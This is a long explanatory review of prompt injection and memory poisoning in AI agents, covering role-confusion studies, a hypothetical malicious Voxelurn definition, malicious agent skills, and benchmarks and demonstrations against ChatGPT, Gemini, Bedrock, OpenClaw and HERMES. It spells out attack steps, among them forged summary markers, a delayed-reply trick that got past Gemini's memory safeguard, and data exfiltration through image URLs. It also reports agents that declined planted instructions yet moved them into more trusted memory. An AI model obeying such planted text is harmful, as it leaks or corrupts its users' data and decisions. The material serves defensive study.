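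The argument is persuasive, but it assumes the wrappers have no other effect. For example, a wrapper that imitates a chat message might also make the command stand out from the surrounding article. Comparing two such wrappers, one naming the user and one naming a tool, largely controls for this.

*Steering role confusion*, a project from a July 2026 research training programme, measured how gpt-oss-20b's hidden states for a command differed when the same text was attributed to the user rather than to a tool. The team then added this difference to the hidden states for the tool version, without changing the text. As they added more of it, the attack's success rate rose from nearly 0% to nearly 80%. Subtracting the difference from the user version reduced the success rate to nearly zero. The team ran 50 attempts at each strength, and random changes to the hidden states did not produce the same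 increase.

This is the most direct evidence that an internal signal for "the user wrote this" makes the model more likely to obey. But it comes from one model and one kind of command, and the difference between the wrappers may contain more than information about roles. The team did not test text that imitates the model's reasoning, so Mogford's doubts about that case remain. For commands falsely attributed to the user, the causal explanation is now more likely than not, at least for gpt-oss-20b.

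However, role confusion may be only part of the process. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal signals on newer models from the Qwen and Gemma families. It scored how well each signal separated attacks from harmless inputs, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An adapted role probe, which measured resemblance to system text, scored 0.82 and 0.80 on successful attacks against the two models, and 0.63 and 0.76 on failed ones. The signal therefore tracks attack success on models that Ye and colleagues did not test.

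A measure of attention did better than the role signal, at 0.95 and 0.89 on successful attacks. Attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one, and this measure rises as the model draws less on the original task. The measure may be closer to the final decision than the role signal is. The comparison is not entirely fair to either measure, though. To get enough successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey strengthened some with a sentence presenting the injected command as authoritative. These attacks made up 234 of the 569 successes against Gemma, and the added sentence could itself raise the role score.

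Recognising an attack does not always prevent it from working. A detector trained to spot injected commands scored higher on failed attacks than on successful ones, perhaps because obvious attacks are also easy to refuse. Gupta and Tembey also cite a study of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in which Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps where the agent had read an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took no defensive action, so confusion about who was speaking can't fully explain those failures.

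### Where the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

All three kinds of parser use a text's form to identify its source. Alexa matched the sound and wording of a name without checking which company the user meant. The database relied on quotation marks, which the attacker could also type. A language model receives a tag that records the source, but its hidden states depend more on how the text is written. An attack can succeed without any of these systems malfunctioning. The matcher finds the closest phrase, the database follows SQL's rules, and the language model continues text using patterns that usually indicate who is speaking.

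The name "prompt injection" can lead people to hope that the kind of fix that works for SQL injection will work for prompts too. Willison (2025) points out that prepared statements, correctly applied, protect against every SQL injection, whereas a filter that caught 99% of attacks would leave no online database safe. Attackers can keep trying until they find the remaining 1%.

One part of the language-model problem has an equivalent repair. Some software converts a role marker typed by a user into the same special token that the developer uses. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared this directly to SQL injection. The developer can prevent it by making the software treat typed markers as ordinary text, so that only the application can create a real one. But this isn't enough, because in the role-probe experiments, text under a correct tool tag still registered mostly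 as the user's, even without a forged token.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that no product can remove. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency's reason is that a model only predicts the next token, so it has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. A prepared statement prevents SQL injection because the database fixes the structure of the query before it receives the value. A language model has no equivalent step, so every token it reads can influence what it does next.

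The agency prefers to compare an agent to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. This describes the harm better than SQL injection does, since an email agent that forwards private messages is using a power its owner gave it. But The Record, reporting on the same guidance, notes that the usual fixes for confused deputies don't work for language models either. Developers can train models to give more weight to role tags, which may make confusion less frequent without ruling it out.

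Agents also differ from databases in that users ask them to act on what they read. A database never needs to run a wizard's affiliation as a command, so its designers lose nothing by making that impossible. But an employee may tell an assistant to make the changes to a document that Alice requests in her email. The assistant then has to follow those instructions but ignore her request to send the document to a new address, even though both requests arrive in the same message under the same tool tag. A perfect separation of commands from data would block both, and the employee would have to copy out Alice's changes by hand.

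## What happens when users can define new commands

Some agents are designed to learn commands from strangers. When a community teaches one shared parser, a phrase that one person defined can later run when someone else types it. Voxelurn, a block-building program by Wang and colleagues, shows this clearly because its parser is a grammar. Each lesson becomes a written rule, so we can work out which later commands it will affect.

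Voxelurn's users start with a core language, a programming language with fewer than 100 grammar rules. "Add red top" puts a red block on top of whatever the user has selected, and "remove has color red" removes every red block. Users can then define shorter phrases, or whole objects such as a palm tree, in terms of existing commands.

### From a definition to a rule

A definition has a head, which is the new phrase, and a body, which is a series of commands that the parser can already read. Suppose a user types "add red top times 3", which Voxelurn can't parse, and supplies the body "repeat 3 [add red top]". If Voxelurn only stored this pair, the new phrase would work for three red blocks on top and nothing else. Instead, a process called grammar induction makes a general rule from the example:

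1. The parser picks out the parts of the head that it understands: "red" is a colour, "top" is a direction and "3" is a number.
2. It looks for the same values in the program it built from the body. Values that appear in both are matches.
3. It replaces each match with the name of its category, in the head and in the program.

For this definition, Wang and colleagues give the rule

A → add C D times N : λCDN. repeat N [add C D]

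where A stands for an action, C for a colour, D for a direction and N for a number. The part before the colon is the pattern that a later command must fit. The part after it is the program to run, and λCDN lists the gaps to fill in. "Add blue left times 5" now works, although nobody taught it.

Larger pieces can match too. "Add red top" is an action that appears in both the head and the body, so Voxelurn can also induce A → A times N : λAN. repeat N [A], which repeats any action. Where several sets of matches are possible, the parser uses the set that scores highest under its current weights, which makes the results hard to predict. Wang (2017), in *Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Interaction*, a doctoral thesis on the same system, reported being unable to predict how each definition would generalise once there were thousands of rules. Giving the same definitions in a different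 order also changed how they generalised, usually for the worse.

### A definition that also deletes

The following attack is a made-up example, not something that happened in Voxelurn. An attacker types "add red top times 3" before anyone else has defined it, and gives it this body:

remove has color red; repeat 3 [add red top]

The colour now appears twice in the body. Voxelurn replaces it in both places, as it should for one of the paper's own examples, in which "add red left and here" means "add red left; add red". The attacker's definition therefore produces the rule

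A → add C D times N : λCDN. remove has color C; repeat N [add C D]

The attacker mentioned only red, but the rule deletes whichever colour the user names.

| What a later user types | What Voxelurn would run |
|---|---|
| add red top times 3 | remove has color red; repeat 3 [add red top] |
| add blue left times 5 | remove has color blue; repeat 5 [add blue left] |
| add green back times 2 | remove has color green; repeat 2 [add green back] |

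With about 10 colours, 6 directions and the numbers from 1 to 10, the pattern covers about 10 × 6 × 10 = 600 commands. The attacker typed one of them, and grammar induction supplied the rest.

If the parser also matched "add red top" as a whole action, it would induce a rule that could do more damage: `A → A times N : λAN. remove has color red; repeat N [A]`. The "red" in the deletion stays fixed because it lies outside the matched phrase. Someone who typed "move left times 4" could then lose every red block without having mentioned a colour.

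This example meets the four conditions for the attack. The attacker has authority over what a phrase does in their own building, but not in anyone else's. The shared parser applies the definition to everybody, the grammar stores it, and a later user loses blocks.

### How much people relied on taught commands

Wang and colleagues recruited workers online and had them copy a fixed structure to show that they could use the core language. Of the 70 who passed, 42 then built whatever they liked. Over three days they made 230 structures and wrote 2,495 definitions, from which Voxelurn induced 2,817 rules. Of the last 10,000 commands that users accepted, 85.9% were in the taught language.

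That figure includes commands people had taught for their own use, so it doesn't show how often they ran a stranger's definition. *Precise but Natural Specifications for Robot Tasks* (Gavran, Boldt and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence on this. It describes Flipper, which applies Voxelurn's method to a simulated robot that carries objects between rooms. In the group that shared definitions, participants used an average of 51 taught commands and 54 core commands each, and most of the taught ones came from other people. The study had only 31 participants across three groups. The paper also reports, anecdotally, that many participants didn't realise these commands were user-defined. Someone who mistakes a taught command for part of the original software has no reason to wonder who wrote it.

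Reading the definitions would have been slow. The body of a definition in Voxelurn contained 6.5 commands on average and as many as 96, so a reader could easily miss one deletion. The finished rules are in a formal language, but few users would want to study 2,817 of them before they started building.

### What the existing safeguards would catch

Voxelurn already had several protections against bad definitions, although its designers were mainly concerned with confusing ones.

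Users cannot redefine the core language. Before Wang and colleagues imposed this restriction, "red" could come to mean many different colours, and the ambiguity spread uncontrollably. If a basic word has three meanings, every command that uses it has at least three readings, and so does every definition built on those commands.

The restriction would not stop the deletion attack, which defines a new phrase and uses "remove" in its ordinary sense. It does limit the damage, because users can always return to commands whose meanings nobody has changed. It also lets people see what the attack does by reading its rule, because "remove has color C" keeps its ordinary meaning there.

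When a command has several possible meanings, Voxelurn shows the results and the user accepts one or rejects them all. This safeguard is the most likely to stop the attack, because a user with a large red tower would see it vanish in the preview and reject that result.

The check depends on the user noticing a problem. According to Wang, a result in Voxelurn could contain from hundreds to tens of thousands of blocks, so a user could easily miss the loss of a few behind a wall. Users also rejected results often, accepting 36,589 of the 64,075 commands they tried (57%), so one more odd result would hardly suggest an attack.

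A preview also tests a rule only in the current situation. If a building contains no blue blocks, deleting all the blue ones changes nothing, so "add blue left times 5" looks correct. Flipper addresses an innocent version of this problem, in which a user might define "visit red triangle" as "move right" because the triangle happens to be on the robot's right. That definition works in the current room but fails in most others. Flipper therefore looks for other programs that would do the same thing in the current room, and prefers one that fits the wording of the command. This helps when a user is careless, but it can't establish what a dishonest user intended.

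Voxelurn shows users the result of every command, so they would still see the deletion when it eventually happened. But by then they might have accepted the phrase many times and stopped checking. A malicious rule could also cause harm through a different command. Most actions in Voxelurn apply to the current selection by default, so the rule could add the requested blocks and quietly enlarge the selection. The user's next "remove" would then delete too much, and that core command would seem to be at fault.

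The parser learns how much weight to give each author's rules, both in general and for each user. When a user chooses one result over another, the parser gives more weight to the rules that produced the chosen result. The participant with the lowest author weight had defined many commands that were a single short word.

The same process would lower the author weight of an attacker whose results people kept passing over. Voxelurn turns scores into probabilities with the formula shown earlier for the calendar request, so if an honest rule and the attacker's rule are otherwise tied, an author weight of −2 reduces the probability of the attacker's rule from 50% to about 12%. But the formula only compares the available candidates, so if the attacker's rule is the only one that fits the phrase, its probability is 100% however low its author's weight, and Voxelurn lists it first. An attacker can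 therefore avoid the penalty by choosing phrases that nobody else has defined.

Harm that the user can't see also distorts the learning. In the building with no blue blocks, the program the user intended and the one that deletes blocks produce the same result. When the user accepts that result, the update favours every derivation that leads to it, so the attacker's rule can gain weight even though the user meant to choose the other program.

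Reusing an attacker's rule can copy its harm into a new rule that doesn't carry the attacker's name. Suppose an honest user accepts "add blue left times 5" in a building without blue blocks, then uses it to define a garden wall. Voxelurn makes the new rule from the full program behind the definition, so the wall's rule includes the deletion too. The honest user is the new rule's author, so the attacker's low weight no longer applies. Deleting the original rule would leave this copy in place.

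A rule and its author received a citation whenever another user accepted a command that relied on the rule. Wang and colleagues paid bonuses to the most cited authors and displayed popular definitions on a leaderboard, where new users could find phrases to try. This gave people a reason to write definitions useful to others.

Credit would not stop the attack and might help it. A citation records that someone accepted a result, even if they didn't notice everything in it. A rule that adds the requested blocks but also does damage out of sight would be cited like any other, and the leaderboard might then promote it to newcomers.

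Of these protections, only the visible results could therefore stop the attack the first time someone else uses the phrase. Even a bad rule that everyone rejects adds another candidate for people to sort through. Flipper lists all the induced rules in a sidebar, which would help a suspicious user trace a deletion to the rule that caused it. But users can remove only the rules they wrote themselves, so the victim would have to ask the attacker or an administrator to remove that rule.

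### Malicious teachers and private parsers

The builders in Wang and colleagues' experiment were paid workers who had passed a qualifying task and could earn bonuses for helping one another. The experiment shows that a community will come to depend on taught commands, but it did not test how well the safeguards would hold against an attacker.

Chkroun and Azaria (2018), in *Did I Say Something Wrong?*, tested a malicious teacher on a very small scale. Their chatbot, Safebot, learns replies from its users and gives them to everyone. Four people used it in turn. The first taught it 15 ordinary responses, and the second, playing a malicious user, added 52, most of them offensive. When the third person received several of the offensive responses and told Safebot to watch its language, Safebot removed them and kept them as examples of what not to learn. The fourth person then tried to teach it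 two offensive replies, and Safebot refused one.

In this pilot, one person's lessons reached a later user, who could correct them because rudeness is obvious. A false opening time or a plug for the teacher's own shop would have been much harder to spot. Spiteful users could also report good replies. *A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2021) describes a version of Safebot that handles this with a counter for each reply. Each use without criticism adds one, each criticism subtracts ten, and Safebot investigates only when the counter reaches zero. A reply with a count of 50 can therefore survive four complaints, which protects good replies from false reports but also protects harmful replies that most people fail to recognise.

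If an agent keeps each user's lessons private, other people's definitions can't affect that user. LIA, the email agent built by Azaria and colleagues, kept lessons private in its user study, although they hoped to share commands between users later. LIA generalises much as Voxelurn does, so a lesson about forwarding mail to Charlie works for any contact. If LIA shared a lesson in which a malicious teacher had added a step that copied the message to an outside address, it would make that copy whichever contact the mail was forwarded to.

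LIA would be more exposed than Voxelurn if its lessons were shared, because it runs the highest-scoring interpretation without offering users a choice of results. In the study, several participants wrote "set a as b" to give field a the value of b, and LIA changed b instead. Users can easily correct that kind of mistake in a draft, but they can't recall a sent email. Sharing would still be tempting, because most participants taught LIA the same two things, how to reply and how to forward, and one good definition of "forward" would have served nearly all of them. The risk is that a bad definition could have reached them all too.

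Karamcheti, Sadigh and Liang (2020), in *Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Decomposition*, also gave every user a separate parser, in their case for a simulated household robot. A user who teaches it to "wash the coffee mug" can then ask it to wash a tomato, but other users can't use what that user taught it. This protects users from each other's definitions, but it also means that each new user has to teach the robot from the beginning.

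### Shared skills for today's agents

Developers have since returned to sharing, now in the form of agent skills, which are packages of instructions that users install to give an agent new abilities. A skill's file begins with a name and a description of when to use the skill, followed by a body of instructions that may include commands or code (*SkillScreen*, 2026). The description serves the same purpose as the head of a Voxelurn definition, and the agent follows the body when a task seems to fit the description.

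Real attackers have used this arrangement. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries and confirmed that 157 were malicious. One was described as a calculator. As in the deletion example, its body did what the description promised, but its script also gave an outsider control of the user's computer. Hidden functions of this kind appeared in all the most sophisticated malicious skills and in none of the simplest. A single attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the 157, mostly by imitating well-known brands. The registries removed every skill the researchers reported.

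The confirmed cases make up only 0.16% of the collection, but a skill usually runs with all of its user's privileges on the computer, while a Voxelurn rule can at worst ruin a model made of blocks. The true share may also be higher. Liu and colleagues searched for suspicious patterns, then ran each of the 4,287 skills they found several times in an isolated environment, with a limit of 60 seconds. A skill that waited longer than that, or waited for a file that the test computer didn't contain, could have done nothing harmful during the tests.

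## How a planted instruction survives in an agent's memory

A malicious skill affects only the people who install it. An attack through long-term memory does not require the user to install anything, because the agent writes memory entries from what it reads while doing other work. In memory poisoning, an outsider gets harmful content into those entries, and the agent uses it in a later session.

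### From a web page to a leaked booking

*When AI Remembers Too Much*, an October 2025 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one such attack from start to finish. The researchers built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for creating agents, and switched on its memory. The assistant could book trips and read web pages.

The victim asked the assistant to read a page about national parks that contained invisible instructions. The assistant gave a normal answer. When the session ended, Bedrock passed the conversation, including the text of the page, to a language model to summarise. Markers showed the model where the conversation began and ended. The invisible text included forged copies of those markers, so the attacker's instructions appeared to be outside the conversation, among the developer's instructions for writing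 the summary. The model copied the attacker's instructions into its summary under an invented heading.

Bedrock saved the summary. Several days later, the victim returned to book a trip, and Bedrock automatically put the summary into the new session's system instructions. The assistant booked the flight and also sent the booking details to the attacker's server by requesting a web address that contained them. The victim saw only a confirmation. Developers can have Bedrock keep memories for up to 365 days, so the leak could have come months after the visit to the page.

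The text entered the first session as a tool result, which should carry no authority, but came back among the system instructions, which models usually prioritize. The victim could see no sign of the attack in the first session because the hidden text targeted the summary, not the conversation.

Unit 42 demonstrated the attack in a setting that favoured the attacker, without Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter against prompt attacks. Amazon replied that the filter is effective, and Unit 42 accepts that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this attack.

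### Four ways into memory

Summarising is one of four write channels identified in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The channels differ in what starts the write and what decides its content. The paper also lists nine weaknesses that let outsiders use these channels. Some are general. For example, agents usually hold the user's messages and outsiders' text in the same context window, and nothing checks an entry between the model's decision to save it and the software storing it.

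The simplest way to plant something in an agent's memory is to tell the agent to remember it. Outsiders can do this because a language model can follow instructions it reads on a web page. An attacker might write on a page that the user prefers to skip two-step login checks and ask the agent to remember this. In a variation, the attacker instructs the agent to ask the user a question that invites a "yes", and to save the entry only if the user gives that answer.

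An agent can also save information to memory because the developer's system prompt tells it to keep anything relevant or important. The model decides what qualifies. Because this policy is vague and the model can lose track of which source a statement came from, an attacker can get text saved without a command by making it look worth keeping. For example, a guide to an office network could give the attacker's address as the place where staff normally re-enter their passwords. An attacker could also invent a record of a successful past task that includes a step to download a file from the attacker's server.

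An agent summarises its context when the context window fills up or a session ends. The prompts for this summary typically don't require the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources. An attacker can repeat a claim in several different wordings so that the model treats it as important. The attacker can also make the text long enough to fill the window and trigger the summary while the claim is still in context.

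Some agents can turn experience into a reusable procedure. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, saves its steps as a skill after it completes a new kind of task, recovers from an error or receives a correction from the user. These skills are similar to the downloadable ones described earlier, but the agent writes them without anyone's approval. If an attacker's document has led the agent to take a harmful step, the skill will include that step, because HERMES does not inspect a new skill before saving it.

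A poisoned procedure can also become harder to remove as the agent uses it. HERMES revises its skills after running them and treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed. Suppose a skill for setting up a data project begins by downloading settings from the attacker's server. The download works, so the next revision keeps it. The agent may then add steps that depend on those settings, so that deleting the download would break the skill. Dash and colleagues infer this from HERMES's design. They tested whether the agent saved a poisoned skill and used it later, but did not measure how the skill changed over many uses.

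### How often agents save and use a planted entry

To compare the channels, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks. They ran it on HERMES and on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with gpt-oss-120b as the language model in both. Each attack hid one piece of harmful text in, for example, a document, an email or a tool's output. After the session, another language model checked whether the agent's memory contained the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. The agent then received a related request in a new session.

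MPBench's "attack success rate" is the share of all attacks in which the agent saved the planted instruction, whether or not any harm followed. Its retrieval success rate (RSR) is the share of those successful attacks in which the agent's later response reflected the instruction. RSR therefore measures more than retrieval, since an agent that loaded the entry but ignored it would not count. Averaged across both agents, the attack success rate was 50.46% and RSR was 41.05%, but the two agents differed greatly.

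| Channel and kind of attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: RSR | HERMES: saved | HERMES: RSR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Explicit instruction, immediate | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Explicit instruction, after the user's reply | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Standing policy, false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| Standing policy, invented past task | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
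| Summarising | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Reusable procedure | not supported | not supported | 58.33% | 61.67% |

Multiplying the two rates in each row gives the share of attacks that succeeded at both stages. The average across rows is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Since both agents ran the same model, the difference must come from the software around it. HERMES saves more readily and puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw loads memories only when the model decides to search for them. HERMES's approach makes an agent more helpful on long projects but also gives a planted entry more chances to influence the agent.

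The test may understate the danger in one respect, because many real agents would receive less warning than the tested agents did. In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the researchers pasted the harmful text beside the user's request, labelled it as external and told the agent not to trust it.

OpenClaw did much worse in another study. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested it and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three models each. They call both harness-based agents, after the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and sessions. The researchers combined each of 30 quiz questions with each of four harmful rules, such as a rule to invite an outsider to every new calendar event. They saved each combination as plain text, a PDF and an image, for a total of 360 files. In the first session, the user asked the agent to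 answer the quiz question. In a later session, the user asked for an ordinary task that the rule applied to, such as creating an event.

OpenClaw saved the rule in 73.7% of attempts on average and followed it in 55.5% of the later sessions. For Claude Code, the figures were 66.9% and 81.7%. Because Claude Code's second figure is higher than its first, most of the later sessions must have started with the rule already in memory. If so, multiplying the averages suggests that about 41% of attempts on OpenClaw and 55% on Claude Code would end in a leak. The gap between OpenClaw's 41% and the 5% in MPBench probably reflects the different models, the wording of the attacks and the absence of a warning label. A success rate applies to the set-up tested and isn't a fixed property of the product.

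The form in which a rule arrived strongly affected whether it was saved. OpenClaw saved 99.4% of the rules that arrived as plain text but only 54.5% of those in images. The agent needs an extra step to read an image, which may make it more likely to treat the content as external. Claude Code saved rules written in the first person, as if the user were asking, 83.0% of the time, compared with 48.1% for an impersonal version. This fits the earlier finding that models judge who is speaking partly by style, but the same change made almost no difference on OpenClaw.

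Huang and colleagues also tested whether the rules faded by having the agents complete up to five harmless quiz tasks before the request that would trigger the rule. The researchers saw no consistent decline, but in all eight combinations of agent and task, the success rate was lower after five harmless tasks than at the start. Half of these drops were under seven percentage points. The largest was on Claude Code, where success with web forms fell from 86.7% to 50.0%.

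The stage at which the attack most often fails depends on the model. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 486 cases run with five models on an agent similar to OpenClaw. On average, the agents saved the planted content in 77.4% of cases, loaded it in a later session in 86.3% of those, and acted on it in 64.6% of the cases where it was loaded. Overall, 41.9% of attacks succeeded. In the online-shopping tests, GLM-5.1 saved only 37.0% of the planted content but acted on everything it later loaded, while Llama-3.1-8B saved 96.3% and acted on 39.6% of what it loaded. Measuring only what the agents saved would have made GLM-5.1 seem much safer than it was.

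These attacks succeeded 73.6% of the time when they planted false facts, 35.5% when they planted instructions to take extra actions, and 6.8% when they planted preferences. If this pattern holds for other agents, planting a wrong account number is more likely to work than planting a preference for a brand.

Users may not notice when a saved instruction changes an agent's work. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) tested rules that alter a decision within an otherwise normal task. In its main example, an imported note tells the agent to name a different company as the recipient of expense payments. The agent saves this rule, so its next expense summary names the wrong company even though the note has been removed. Across four combinations of agent and model, rules saved from outside material changed between 59% and 76% of the later decisions they targeted. In 55.71% of cases, on average,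 the agent adopted the attacker's choice and finished the task without showing any unusual behaviour. These figures don't show how readily agents save such rules, because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention.

*Bad Memory* (2026) describes tests of two agent systems in which models refused to carry out a malicious instruction but left it in their memory files, where a later session or a weaker model could still act on it. Some agents deleted the instruction or added a security rule, while others moved it to a more trusted location.

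### Where entries get lost and where they multiply

An agent's memory system decides what to extract from each session, how to store it and what to load later. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five of these systems. They built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with each task in a separate session. The attacker's text appeared once, in a tool result, and the agent then continued with ordinary work.

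The following results come from 93 sequences run with GPT-5.6-Luna in which all the tasks were of the same kind. The second column shows the share of sequences in which all or part of the planted text entered memory. The last column shows the share in which the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task.

| Memory system | Saved | Later tasks that loaded it | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected |
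|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Four of the systems almost always saved the attacker's text, so most of the differences arose after the text was saved. In one banking sequence, Graphiti stored an exact copy, but its search returned only short facts about how people and things were related, and these didn't include the text. A-MEM searches notes on whole sessions, so it is more likely to find the text again. Mem0 saved the text less often, perhaps because it reduces each session to a few facts.

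An agent can also make new copies of planted text. Suppose it loads a false rule about forwarding invoices, follows it, and then saves a record of what it did. That record now contains the rule too. Yang and colleagues call it persistence when the original entry survives, and propagation when the agent creates further entries containing the planted text. In A-MEM, 39.7% of the tasks that loaded planted text loaded at least one such copy, sometimes together with the original. In those cases, deleting the original entry would not have removed all the planted text.

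The researchers then had another model rewrite the attacks for each memory system, using feedback from trial runs. This raised the share of later tasks affected to 44.0% for A-MEM and 46.3% for Letta, so the figures in the table are not an upper limit.

A well-filled memory weakened the attack. In the hardest test for the attacker, the agent's memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, and each sequence mixed all four kinds of task. The attack then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, with Memora, and none with Letta. But because the sequences were long, the attack on Memora still succeeded at least once in 45.2% of them.

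### The chance of harm over many sessions

A simple formula shows how these chances add up. Let w be the probability that the agent saves the planted entry, and q the probability that a saved entry causes harm in any one later session. Assume that the attacker makes one attempt, that q stays the same, that sessions are independent of one another and that nobody deletes the entry. The probability that a saved entry does no harm in n sessions is (1 − q)^n, so the probability of harm at least once is

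w(1 − (1 − q)^n).

With the illustrative values w = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the chance of harm in the first later session is 0.05. Over 20 sessions, (1 − q)^n falls to about 0.12, so the chance of harm rises to about 0.44. It cannot exceed 0.5, because half of the attempts put nothing into memory.

This limit makes the saving stage important for defence. Halving w cuts the 20-session risk from 0.44 to 0.22, while halving q cuts it only to 0.32, and the risk still climbs towards 0.5 with more sessions. Regular memory checks also help. If the owner has a 10% chance of finding and deleting the entry after each harmless session, the risk over 20 sessions falls to about 0.26.

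The assumption that sessions are independent can be badly wrong. When Yang and colleagues tested Letta, the attack affected 15.3% of later tasks, and every sequence had at least two later tasks. If the tasks had been independent, the attack would have succeeded at least once in 28% or more of the sequences, but it did so in only 16.7%. It repeatedly affected tasks in that small group of sequences and never succeeded in the rest. For a system like this, a formula that assumes independence overstates how many users are harmed and understates how often those users are harmed.

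### Text that an agent rereads without any memory

An agent with no long-term memory can still read the same attack in every conversation. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard in which each tool's provider writes a description of it. The software puts these descriptions into the context window so that the model can choose a tool. A malicious description therefore returns as long as the tool stays connected, and clearing the agent's memory doesn't remove it.

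A model may reread a planted instruction and still not obey it. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to a fake translation tool whose description told the agent to call it whenever it came across garbled text. They gave the agent a 20-round task, with a tool call in each round, and placed the garbled text at a different point in each test. With Qwen-2.5-72B, the attack sometimes worked in the early rounds, but its success rate soon dropped to almost zero. With the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, it failed from the start.

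The researchers suspected that the model didn't mention the garbled text in its reasoning, and so never connected it with the tool's description, which was in its context window throughout. To test this, they started the model's reasoning for it with a few words that mentioned corrupted text. Qwen-2.5-7B then called the malicious tool about 90% of the time or more, whichever round the text appeared in.

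An attacker can't normally write a model's reasoning, so Zhou and colleagues developed SEAL, which searches for a trigger text that leads the model to produce such words itself. They measured success as the share of possible rounds in which the trigger made the agent call the malicious tool. Across seven kinds of task on Qwen-2.5-7B, the simple attack scored between 0% and 33%, while SEAL with garbled text scored between 33% and 100%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the simple attack scored between 40% and 100%, so how much it fades depends heavily on the model.

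These tests measured persistence over many rounds of a single task, not from one conversation to the next. But each new conversation starts with a short context, and Qwen-2.5-72B was most likely to follow the simple attack when its context was short. An attack that fades during a long task may therefore work again in a new conversation.

### Demonstrations and attacks found in use

*Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a 2024 demonstration. When ChatGPT's Mac application read a malicious web page for a user, the page got it to save an instruction to memory. In every later conversation, the instruction made ChatGPT send everything the user typed and every reply to Rehberger's server by including the text in the web address of an invisible image it loaded from there.

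Rehberger told OpenAI in May 2024 that web pages could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report, classing it as a model safety issue and not a security concern. In June, Rehberger sent the full demonstration, and in September OpenAI blocked the leak of messages through images in the Mac application. Web pages could still write to ChatGPT's memory at that time, so the fix would not have stopped a planted lie about, say, a bank account.

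To protect against planted memories, Google's Gemini generally refused to use its memory tool while handling untrusted text. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published on Embrace The Red in February 2025, shows how Rehberger got around this. Hidden instructions in a document about Albert Einstein made Gemini end its summary with a question to the user and a condition under which it should save some new facts. When the user answered "yes", Gemini treated saving them as the user's wish and recorded that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

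MPBench's attacks that wait for the user's reply use the same method. On OpenClaw, they got into memory in 68% of cases, compared with 18% for immediate commands. Google rated the risk in Gemini as low in likelihood and impact. The user had to keep talking after reading the document, and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved something. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual user could still be significant, which is fair if the false entry concerns health or money.

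Researchers carried out the attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini and Bedrock as demonstrations and reported no real victims. Microsoft (2026), however, found companies trying to plant entries in the memories of the public's assistants. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and identified 50 different prompts written to do this, from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law.

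Most of the links sat behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled message that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and free software for making such buttons was easy to find. The request carries the user's role tag, as does injected text that a user pastes into a chatbot, so respecting the tags would not stop it.

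Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or whether any recommendation changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some behaviours previously reported in Microsoft's Copilot no longer worked. The report's story of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier weeks after clicking a button is hypothetical. Even a saved entry might have little effect, because planted preferences did so poorly in the tests by Xie and colleagues. Still, Microsoft points out that an assistant that trusts a company's website could also trust comments that strangers post there, which would let those strangers benefit from the company's entry.

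### A new problem or an old one with a delay

Dash and colleagues argue that memory poisoning is fundamentally different from prompt injection, mainly because a planted fact may contain no command. It looks like ordinary information, so detectors that search for suspicious instructions miss many such entries. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security company Conscia points out that an assistant may act on a planted memory weeks later, when the attacker is no longer involved.

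Xie and colleagues instead treat the stored attack as a longer-lasting form of prompt injection. They compare it to stored cross-site scripting, in which a website saves an attacker's code and later runs it in another visitor's browser. On this view, the model misidentifies the source of an instruction, as in ordinary prompt injection, and memory only delays the effect.

Yang and colleagues found that, before they tuned the attacks, the agent obeyed the planted text in 21% to 25% of the tasks in which it first read that text. When a later task loaded the text from memory, the agent obeyed at nearly the same rate, within two percentage points for four of the five memory systems. This supports the idea that memory delays the attack without making the text much more or less effective.

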